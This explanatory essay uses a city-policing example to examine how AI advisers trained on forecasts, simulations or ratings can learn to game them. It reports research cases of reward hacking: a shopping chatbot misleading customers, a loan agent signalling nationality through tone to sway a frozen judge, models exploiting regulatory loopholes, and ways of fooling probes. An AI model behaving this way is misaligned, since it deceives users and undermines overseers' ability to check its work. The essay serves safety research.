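A forecast of 40 leads to a result of 50. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 50, the result is 55. The error halves with each round, and the forecasts approach 60, where forecast and result agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining reaches one if the measure of error has a suitable shape and people react weakly enough to the forecast. In this example, the result must change by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. If it changed by more, every correction would lead to a larger error.

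A stable forecast doesn't guarantee a good result. If people reacted differently, a forecast of 30 might come true by frightening families away, while a forecast of 70 might come true by attracting them. A forecaster scored only on accuracy would score equally well with either. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". Similarly, the forecaster might score even better by steering the city towards whichever future is easier to predict.

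The city can avoid most of this during training by keeping the forecasts private, since only the training algorithm needs them. But even a private forecast affects the future if the city uses it to choose a plan.

### Keeping forecasters honest when the city acts on their forecasts

In a decision market, people predict the result of each possible action, and an organisation uses those predictions to choose one. It later pays people for their accuracy, but only the chosen action produces a result, so nobody can check the other predictions. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed that people can earn more by lying under this arrangement.

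Suppose the market gives plan A a 60% chance of success and plan B a 50% chance. Maria knows that the true chances are 60% and 10%. The market pays forecasters according to how much they reduce the squared error of its estimate. If Maria reports honestly, the city chooses A, and she earns nothing because the market's estimate for A was already right. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance, the city chooses B, and she earns an expected 0.16 for correcting the estimate for B. Her lie about A doesn't reduce her payment, because nobody carries out A.

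Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every action some chance of being the one carried out. The market divides each payment by the chance that the city would choose that action. If the city picks its second choice 10% of the time, Maria's expected earnings are:

| | City always picks its first choice | City picks its second choice 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 60%, B 10% | 0 | +0.16 |
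| Lying: A 5%, B 10% | +0.16 | −0.14 |

If Maria reports honestly under the new rule, B still goes ahead a tenth of the time, and she then gets ten times the usual payment. If she lies, she risks a loss on A that is also ten times the usual size. Honest reporting now earns her the most.

Random choice also removes the problem in the hiring example, as long as the forecaster knows the plan was chosen at random, because a random choice gives no evidence about whether a crime wave is coming. But every plan in the market must have some chance of selection, including plans everyone considers bad. Making that chance smaller makes the possible payments larger. At a 1% chance, the market multiplies them by 100. A wrong choice does little harm when a newspaper sends a few readers the wrong discount, but a city might spend ten years on the wrong policing plan.

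The result applies to forecasters who gain from influencing the decision. An AI that learned from old questions and is not trained further gets no reward for steering the city's decision. If the city keeps retraining the AI on the plans the city chose, the AI has the same incentive as Maria, though a particular training run might not teach it to act on that incentive.

### What training would exploit

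Even an honest forecaster is not safe to use as a reward, because training the adviser amounts to a search for plans that get high forecasts, and the easiest ones to find are those the forecaster overrates. Suppose the search tries 1,000 plans that have no effect, and the forecaster's errors are random, with a typical size of 3 points. The highest forecast among them will be about +10 points, and a reform that truly adds 5 points will usually get a lower forecast.

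Systematic errors are worse, because the adviser can learn to trigger them. An AI forecaster might give higher forecasts to plans with a university partner because its training data includes many successful examples. The adviser would learn to add a university partner to every plan. Contests like the Metaculus Cup don't test for this, since nobody writes the questions to get a high forecast.

The adviser can also affect what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster relies on the adviser's description of a plan, the adviser can leave out the plan's drawbacks. In a related example from interest-rate forecasting, Good Judgment argues that an AI's forecast will move whenever the market does if it relies on market prices, while its own superforecasters held steady through a jump that no real news had caused and turned out to be right. Anyone who could move those prices could therefore move the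 AI's forecast. The city could have the forecaster do its own research and ignore the adviser's description. Myopic training also helps, because it removes the reward for recommending something in January that distorts the evidence available in June. Neither precaution stops the adviser from choosing a plan whose harm the forecaster has no information about.

A bad plan can earn a high reward even when the forecast is perfectly accurate, as in the example of closing the front desks where people report crimes. The same can happen with a survey. Suppose the city rewards its adviser based on the predicted share of residents who will say in ten years that they feel safe, and the adviser proposes heavy fines for minor offences in the poorest districts. The forecaster correctly predicts 80%, because many of the people who feel least safe will have moved away.

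### Getting the forecaster to reveal what it knows

To predict the survey in that example, the forecaster must somehow represent the fact that people will leave. If the city could extract that knowledge, it could reject the plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about this problem, and its example is the predictor whose cameras show falsely happy faces.

The natural approach is to train a second system, which they call a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Are the residents really safer?" People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

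- A **direct translator** reports what the predictor knows.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the same survey, and gives that answer.

The translator and the reporter that imitates a person disagree only when the evidence would fool a person. Nobody can provide correct answers for those cases, so training might produce either one. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or need a lot of computation, but for each one they could describe a situation in which it would fail. In some of these situations, imitating a person is simpler than translating an alien way of thinking.

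Earlier research sought a method that would work even in the worst case, and later research has had some success with easier cases. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the right answer in the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

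Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to the city's in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets in which several measurements indicate a good outcome, sometimes because it happened and sometimes because something interfered with the measurements. The task is to tell these cases apart, starting from a model that predicts the measurements well. Their techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were far from perfect.

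In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying they knew it. The researchers could often get a model to reveal the fact, for example by writing the beginning of its answer.

These results are encouraging because they show that a model's knowledge can be accessible even when its answers are wrong. But the researchers planted the false answers and knew the truth in every case. If the city already suspected that people were leaving, it would know to ask about that, but it would have no list of the other ways a survey can mislead. And once the adviser's reward depends on a probe as well as on the forecast, training will favour plans that the forecast overrates and the probe fails to flag.

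### Predicted consequences as a training signal

The *WM-PPO* method already trains an AI on predictions of what its actions will lead to. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on text-based games with tasks such as washing a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The AI gets a reward of 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. If it puts the plate away dirty, the final 0 doesn't show which step was wrong.

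PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, includes a network called a critic, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the current situation. WM-PPO adds a world model, which predicts what the player would see after an action. Training then works like this:

1. At each step, the player suggests several actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts what would follow each one.
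3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation.
4. Training makes the actions with better predicted situations more likely, including actions that the player never carried out.

Suppose the player is holding the dirty plate. If the critic gives a 70% chance of success after washing it and a 5% chance after putting it away, training favours washing, even though the game is far from over.

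However, when Gao and colleagues tested the critic on pairs of actions from the same situation, it picked the better one only 57% of the time. Its accuracy was 71% in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most. WM-PPO therefore also tries some of the alternative actions for real and plays on to the end. It uses the results to judge how far to trust a gap of a given size between the critic's estimates, and weights each comparison accordingly in training.

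With about the same amount of real play, the player completed 87.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, compared with 63.5% for a player trained with ordinary PPO. In ScienceWorld, which has harder tasks based on school science, it completed 52.9%, compared with 39.3% with PPO. Once trained, the player no longer needs the world model or the critic.

This is good evidence that predictions can replace some real experience, but the predictions reach only one step ahead. The critic evaluates everything after that, and it learned to do this from the real endings of games that last at most 40 steps. If each step were a month of policing, 40 steps would take just over three years, and the city would have to go through many such periods to train a useful critic. The games also have no definition gap, because the designers reward exactly what they want.

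In an early test, the world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the player had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed something new. Forecasting the effects of an untried policing plan would depend heavily on the second kind of prediction. Since the city has no critic trained on the outcomes of such plans, it might do better to have the people on its panel judge the predicted consequences.

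## Should the evaluator see a simulated future before judging?

Before the panel rates a policing plan, the city could show it a simulation of the plan's consequences. The panel would then be giving hindsight feedback, which is a rating made after seeing an action's real or simulated consequences. Rating the action without seeing them is called foresight feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, favour simulated hindsight because an AI can distort what people expect to happen. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, favour foresight because reward hacking returned in one of their experiments when they based ratings on results.

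### Why a simulated outcome is harder to distort

Someone who rates advice right after hearing it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser has just influenced that guess. To describe this problem, Liang and colleagues write s for the true state of the world after the conversation, such as which televisions have which features, and z for the user's state of mind, including whatever the AI told her. U(s, z) is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on state of mind z.

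- **Foresight value** is the average of U(s, z) over the states *she* thinks likely, given z.
- **Hindsight value** is the average of U(s, z) over the states *the simulator* thinks likely.

Her state of mind affects both values because it determines what she buys. It also affects the foresight value's estimate of how good the purchase is.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A good purchase is worth +1, a useless one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K, she is 95% sure it does and buys it.

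| | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate simulator | Hindsight value, simulator wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot lies, and she buys | +0.9 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Chatbot tells the truth, and she leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike training on foresight, which favours the lie, training on hindsight favours the truth even when the simulator makes mistakes. Developers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. What the chatbot said about the television then can't influence the simulator, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a bad television sound better.

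This argument applies to the AI's words but not to its recommendations. If the simulator wrongly treats every TV from one brand as 8K, simulated customers will be happy with that brand, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it. A shop can prevent this by giving the simulator a list of product features. No such list exists for the effects of policing plans, so an AI adviser could still learn to propose whatever the simulator overrates.

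Liang and colleagues also work out how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only N steps ahead. If the benefit at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount on later steps, a comparison between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If each year of city life is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. A comparison based on ten simulated years could be wrong by as much as 3.1 points, and one based on thirty years by 0.4. According to the proof, a long enough simulation brings ratings as close to ideal as anyone likes. But the proof assumes that the evaluator correctly values what the simulation shows her, and much of the disagreement with MONA's developers is about that assumption.

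### What simulated hindsight did for chatbots

*RLHS*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, tested two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots for online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

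The researchers knew every option's features, so they could calculate how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable option's price divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

When the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In the main hindsight version, called partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the item she had bought met her requirement. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

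| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. At least 71% must have bought something that failed their requirement, because no other result scores below zero. Hindsight made the chatbot useful, although its score of 0.18 is still low. Most of the improvement came from the weaker simulator, as expected from the independence argument. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses.

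The effect also appeared outside shopping. On one set of questions that tests whether a model invents facts, Llama-3-8B originally got 41% right. After training only on shopping conversations, it got 38% right with immediate ratings and 52% with hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and decided what to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it.

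| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that training with simulated hindsight produced a better shopping adviser, but weaker evidence that people can judge simulated futures, because an AI judged the simulated futures during training and the participants saw the true product information. In a separate check of ten scenarios, the AI judge always preferred the same shop as the majority of people, but choosing between two shops is much easier than choosing between two futures for a city.

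The paper also describes a failure by a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. She would be satisfied in hindsight, because the racks adjust and she never learns about the cheaper model. A panel that sees a fairly safe city in 2036 could likewise overlook a better plan, unless the simulation also shows the city under other plans.

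### How played-out results brought a hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval on their loan task, where using the applicant's nationality raises the score even though the designers want the model to ignore it. They replaced the model that checked each summary for references to nationality with a frozen model, one that training doesn't change, which read the summary and decided on the loan. The score for that decision became the summary's approval reward.

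The training was still myopic, but the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decision often changed.

Such a signal can be subtle, as in this example from the ordinary training runs. A teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary included the phrase "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when her application listed her as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" and "careful consideration" when it listed her as English with the same finances. Under the scoring rule, the correct decisions were to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

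Using a frozen model stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still influence the frozen model. In the ordinary runs, summaries written early in training also influenced an untrained reader. The agent became much better than an untrained reader at using its own hints only later in training.

Myopic training could not prevent this, because simulating the rest of the episode puts the later reward into the rating of the first step. A slanted summary can earn up to 1, while decisions that ignore nationality can earn at most 0.4. Similarly, in policing, an evaluator would rate January's guidance on recording crime by simulating the months to June and counting the recorded assaults. The guidance would get a high rating in January, even though training ignores everything that happens later.

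### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce an approval reward, roughly from safest to least safe. The further down the list, the more the rating depends on results.

| Method | What the panel would ask about January's guidance |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes with the overseer's own plan | Would this help *us* if we ran the department from here? |
| Overseer's prediction of the action's value | Does this look useful if the adviser carries on from here? |
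| A more powerful predictor | What result does a prediction market or research team expect? |
| Simulated outcomes with the overseer acting | How does a simulated city do if we make the later decisions? |
| Simulated outcomes with the AI acting | How does it do if the adviser makes them? |
| Recreating ordinary reinforcement learning | How did the real city do? |

It is very safe to have the overseer judge an action by imagining that she finishes the job herself, but this restricts the agent to plans she could carry out. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for her to predict the action's value herself. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

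A more powerful predictor can detect good plans that the overseer would miss, but it can also detect a hack and predict that the hack will succeed. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

The paper is not entirely consistent about prediction markets. An earlier passage lists them, along with tournaments and whole research projects, as acceptable ways to put more effort into foresight, provided nobody uses the action's actual outcome. The later passage warns about them, and the team repeated the warning in 2025, saying that an overseer should not consult a highly accurate predictor and then rate whether she likes the outcome. The two passages are compatible if the predictor has to explain its predictions. If a research team tells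 the panel that assaults will fall because officers will record them as disorder, the panel can object, but it can't do this with a market price because the price comes without an explanation.

If the overseer acts in a simulation herself, she will rarely complete an elaborate hack by accident. But an agent that can steer her choices has a reason to set up a hack and lead her into finishing it, as the summary's tone led the frozen model. Letting the AI act in a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect simulator at least doesn't reward the AI for exploiting parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out, whereas using the real outcome removes MONA's protection altogether.

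RLHS most resembles a simulation in which the overseer acts, since the simulated customer makes the purchase and then judges it. The chatbot's whole job is to steer her choice, so the method depends on her recognising a bad purchase afterwards. In their reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight as a remedy for flattery, a form of single-step reward hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they would rather keep foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as having an AI help the overseer.

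### Replacing the perfect overseer

The safest results in MONA's box-pushing game, Camera Dropbox, came from approval that the researchers calculated perfectly. Heath replaced it with learned approval from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended result, and the other the chance that it would lead to the camera-blocking hack. The reward was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 30% and 10% earned 0.2.

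The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make it competent or bring the hack back.

Heath ran most of the settings only once, in one small game. The second classifier also has to be trained on examples of the hack, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised. Heath did not test approval from simulated outcomes, so the study provides little evidence about whether safety declines in the order of the six methods. It does suggest that a safe rating can contain too little information to teach an agent much.

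### When each piece of advice applies

The two groups' experiments are compatible if hindsight corrects mistaken predictions but not the standard for judging outcomes. In the shop, the customer wrongly predicts what she will get but recognises a bad purchase once she sees it. In the loan task, the scoring rule is wrong, so playing out the decision teaches the agent to satisfy it.

| | Rating without an outcome | Rating after a simulated or played-out outcome |
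|---|---|---|
| Shopping, where the outcome shows whether the customer got what she needed | Chatbot misleads customers | Chatbot becomes more truthful |
| Loans, where the outcome score rewards using nationality | Decisions ignore nationality | Decisions depend on nationality |

The dishwasher example also fits, because partial hindsight covered the racks but not the price of the alternatives, and the chatbot gave poor advice on price.

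This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment was designed to test it, and the two differ in their models, tasks and ratings. A better test would repeat the loan experiment with a scoring rule that depends only on the applicant's finances. If the explanation is right, approval from the frozen model should do little harm in that version.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence of what happens when the outcome measure is wrong. The team built 72 simulated institutions with written rules and a score for success. A model proposed strategies, and a frozen simulator worked out their results. For 32 of the institutions, the team used real regulations but removed the amendments that regulators had later added to close loopholes. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but during training it rediscovered 61% of the ones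 those amendments had closed. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole.

The untrained model already found 54% of the loopholes when sampled just as many times, so many of them were not hard to find, and the model may have read about some of them. The set-up also pushed the model to keep looking for new exploits, because each successful one led to a rule against it. But the model could not reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. This suggests that it was exploiting the rules rather than quirks of the simulator, and that a more accurate simulator wouldn't have removed those loopholes.

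The policing panel could be wrong about what a plan will do, and a good simulation would help with that. The panel could also judge the simulated city by recorded crime, and the adviser would then learn to reduce how much crime gets recorded. A simulation could help here too, because it can show assaults that never reach the police records. The panel would see that the January guidance lowered the official count but that just as many people were injured.

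### What a city simulator would have to get right

To compare plans, developers can restart a simulated city from the same morning in 2026 as often as training requires, which they can't do with a real city. But the comparison is only useful if the simulator correctly predicts how each plan changes the city.

A simulated future is very difficult to check. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under an untried policy. Past records aren't neutral either, because past policy helped produce them. If police mostly searched for drugs in poor districts, a simulator built from arrest records will put most drug crime there, and a plan to search those districts again will look sensible. Luo and colleagues want developers to check simulations of marginalised groups against what members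 of those groups report about their own lives, and to treat a mismatch as a failure of the model.

Current simulations often get much weaker checks. According to *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), 15 of 35 studies of simulated societies relied only on subjective validation. A panel that trusted such a simulator would again be judging by appearances. The paper also notes that groups of simulated people tend to drift towards agreement. In a city simulation, this could make almost any police reform look popular after a few years.

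The simulator would also have to get institutions right. In one test in that paper, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership, when in reality each had made a separate commitment to the same government programme. A similar mistake about the relationship between the police, prosecutors and courts could change the result of an entire plan.

Small errors also compound over time. If a simulator had a 99% chance of getting each month right, and a mistake in one month spoiled everything after it, only 30% of ten-year runs would be entirely correct. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many real errors would cancel out or fade. A shop simulator, by contrast, has to predict only one purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that asking a language model a simple question may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period.

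Some uses of simulation don't need this much accuracy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, found that simulations could help officials when designers built them around the officials' work, though it cautions that the benefit varies between policy areas. For example, a simulated evacuation can help a planner notice a blocked exit even if the simulation is unrealistic. Training an AI adviser requires more accuracy because the adviser would receive a reward from every run, including the unrealistic ones.

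The AI would also learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses during training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this in an AI trained to help simulated users. When the simulator gave very uniform replies, the agent earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, but became worse at the actual task. An agent trained with more varied replies did better when a different model played the user. A city could similarly use several simulators built by different teams, though they might all share an error from the same police records.

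Developers can correct a simulator when real results arrive quickly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two systems in which a frozen model predicts how AI experiments will turn out and another model trains on the predictions. One system uses real experiments to adjust the predicted scores at every training step. The other runs a few of the highest-rated proposals and gives the simulator their results. The city could check the first months of a simulation this way, but not the tenth year.

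Even with an excellent simulator, the panel couldn't watch ten years of city life for every plan, so someone would have to choose what the panel sees. If the adviser wrote the summary, its wording could influence the panel again, as the loan summaries influenced the frozen model. The city could instead set the contents before training starts. Every summary would include results from the same survey, injury figures and stories from randomly chosen residents, along with the same information for a city that changed nothing.

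For the AI that helps someone work out what she values, it also matters whether her present self or her simulated future self rates the outcome. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob would be glad of his conspiracy theories once he believed them, so the rating should come from today's Bob watching the simulation, not from the simulated believer. Real hindsight doesn't allow this, because Bob will already have changed by the time he gives the rating. But today's Bob might also reject a future in which he had changed his mind for good reasons, unless the simulation lets him hear those reasons, which would give the AI another chance to persuade him.

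## Can the reasoning be judged instead of the result?

Even with a simulator, the panel has to judge a simulated result that nobody can confirm for ten years. The panel could instead check how the adviser reached its recommendation. This is process supervision, which rewards the steps of reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards the final result.

People already trust many conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. In Ought's 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give the example of archaeologists estimating the age of the first stone tools. Nobody can go back and look, but the archaeologists can date the layer of sediment around the tools, and other people can check their method.

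### Breaking a long task into short steps

Ought works through the question of whether to take iron supplements:

1. Clarify the question, including which kind of iron, which benefits matter and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies.
3. Check whether each study asked a similar question about similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
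4. Discard the studies that fail any check.
5. Write a summary that explains the remaining evidence.
6. If no studies remain, loosen the question and search again.

A person can demonstrate any of these steps to an AI, or rate its attempt, without knowing whether iron supplements work. If a step is too hard to judge, people can divide it again. They can also teach an AI to divide tasks and rate how well it does. Medical reviewers already divide up the assessment of a study's risk of bias. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests AI on a standard checklist that splits the risk into six categories and requires evidence for each judgement, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

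The policing adviser could follow the same procedure to decide whether foot patrols make residents safer. The first step, clarifying what "safer" means, would matter most. If the adviser defines it as "fewer recorded crimes", it can do every later step perfectly and still recommend closing the desks where people report crimes. Process supervision therefore closes the definition gap only if the people checking the first step notice the bad definition.

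Ought claims two benefits for judging the reasoning. The first is that AI could help with tasks whose results arrive too late for training, such as policy and long-range forecasting. Otherwise, AI would improve mainly at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. The second is that a system can't learn to game an outcome measure if training never uses one. It could still learn to please whoever checks the steps.

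The essay also explains why developers might abandon the approach. Suppose the adviser has separate parts that find studies, check them and write the summary. If a developer trains all three together on the panel's ratings, the summaries get higher ratings. But the part that finds studies may learn to pass on whichever ones make an impressive summary, so its label no longer describes what it does. Ought thinks such end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure, and it had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Ought suggests that part of a process-based system could review proposed changes and reject any that blur a component's role, but expects this protection to be fragile.

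Where results arrive quickly, later developments mostly support the worry. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rewarding mathematics only when the final answer matches, and leaving out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it stopped because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because using a model as the judge led to reward hacking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned step rewards as a supplement to outcome checks. One method in that survey rewards good reasoning about code only when the finished program works.

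For ten-year tasks, end-to-end training has no real results to use, so developers would be tempted to fall back on recorded crime.

### Two meanings of "process-based"

Byrnes points out that Ought and Karnofsky base process-based supervision on different ideas. Ought wants a system made of small steps that people understand, with as little opaque computation as possible. Karnofsky wants training never to use the results of the AI's actions in the world. Under his version, an AI could think unobserved for five hours, as long as it had no contact with the outside world, and then propose an email, which a person would rate before anyone sent it. MONA is process-based in Karnofsky's sense.

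A system can have either property without the other:

| | Training ignores real consequences | Training uses real consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Short steps that people understand | People rate each step of a literature review | Developers adjust those steps until recorded crime falls |
| Long stretches of opaque thinking | A panel rates the finished plan in advance | Ordinary training on recorded crime |

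The city needs both properties because each protects against a different problem. If training ignores a plan's consequences, the AI isn't rewarded for interfering with later measurements, but people may have no idea why the plan looks good. Understandable steps let people find a bad assumption, but training on recorded crime would still favour whichever understandable steps lower the figure. The experiments below mostly test the first property, ignoring consequences.

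### What the mathematics experiments found

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school math problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people look for mistakes in solutions whose final answer was right. In one such solution, a model worked out that someone uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly concluded that he uses 12 in two days.

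In the table, the model always writes 96 solutions to each problem. It then gives either its most common answer or the one a reward model favours.

| What the model learned from | How it chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
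| Worked solutions by people | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps barely changed how often the answers were right, but it made the reasoning much more reliable. The figures for wrong steps are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters sometimes disagreed.

The reward models were trained only on final answers, but their predictions matched people's labels for individual steps more often (85%) than the final-answer labels they had been trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than solving the problem. They caution that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. In other fields, a bad step such as manipulating users can help produce the desired result.

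OpenAI then used far more step labels on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying together its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

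This reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Those two models had been trained on different data, so the team also ran smaller experiments in which only the type of supervision differed. Process supervision produced better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team found little difference in final-answer accuracy because it had far fewer step labels.

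These reward models only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained to get high scores from them, so the 78.2% is little evidence of whether the step scores would stay accurate if it were.

The labellers also had help that a policing panel would lack. Lightman's team gave them the correct final answers, and Uesato's team gave them complete reference solutions. Lightman's team also used the answers to choose what to label, looking for solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Each of these had to contain a step the reward model had misjudged. The city won't have the results it needs to search for its panel's mistakes this way until 2036.

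Early in the project, when people chose how each solution continued, it often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very little progress. The same problem could easily occur in policing, where an adviser rewarded for sound steps could keep commissioning surveys and never recommend anything.

### A theorem about outcome supervision

Step labels are expensive, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether they are necessary in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Suppose a shop's receipts list the items and the total but no prices. If bread and milk cost $5, and two loaves and a milk cost $8, then bread must be $3 and milk $2. With enough varied receipts, you can work out every price from the totals. Similarly, an algorithm can look for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then train on those rewards as if someone had labelled each step.

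The main theorem limits how far wrong these rewards can be when they are used to evaluate a policy. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded outcomes, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, or how much more often the new policy takes some action in some situation than the policy that produced the records did. If the new policy takes an action that appears in no record, C is infinite, because the records can't be used to estimate that action's value.

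If a task has ten times as many steps, keeping the same bound requires 1,000 times as many outcomes. The number of outcomes needed grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially, which is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means. Jia and colleagues conclude that where process supervision does better in practice, the training algorithms are probably the reason.

Good coverage is a strong assumption in long tasks. In the earlier puzzle example, the agent gets all 100 puzzles right in about one run in 38,000, so its records contain almost no examples of the last stages of a perfect run. For a policy that solves every puzzle, C would be in the tens of thousands.

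The theorem shows that totals can replace step labels when there are plenty of totals. For the city, the main problem is n, because each outcome takes a decade of policing. If none has arrived, n is zero and the theorem provides no guarantee. The city could use old records instead, as it would for a surrogate index, but C would be infinite for any plan that includes something no city has tried.

### Where step labels come from when nobody knows the answer

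Many process rewards still depend on outcomes, though less visibly. *LeanPRM* (2026) explains that most step labels come either from people or from the results of continuing a solution. In the second method, a model finishes the problem several times from a given step. If 6 of 8 attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 75%. Scoring a step in a policing plan this way would require eight continuations of a decade each, or a trusted simulator. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI agents act outside mathematics, developers generally have to estimate whether an action was correct from its eventual outcome.

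*LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, instead of from outcomes. Lean can check each step of a proof even when the theorem has no final answer to compare with. Parts of the policing adviser's work can be checked in a similar way, such as its staffing sums and its quotations from studies. But no such program can check how much a trial in one city reveals about another, or how many extra stops a fall in assaults would justify.

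People might still judge such steps well, as experienced professionals do, but automated judges have had trouble with expert reasoning even in medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested models on medical arguments that contained an error. One model built to judge medical reasoning recognised 83.8% of the wrong steps but only 39.9% of the correct ones. Training on its ratings would have penalised most of the correct steps in those arguments.

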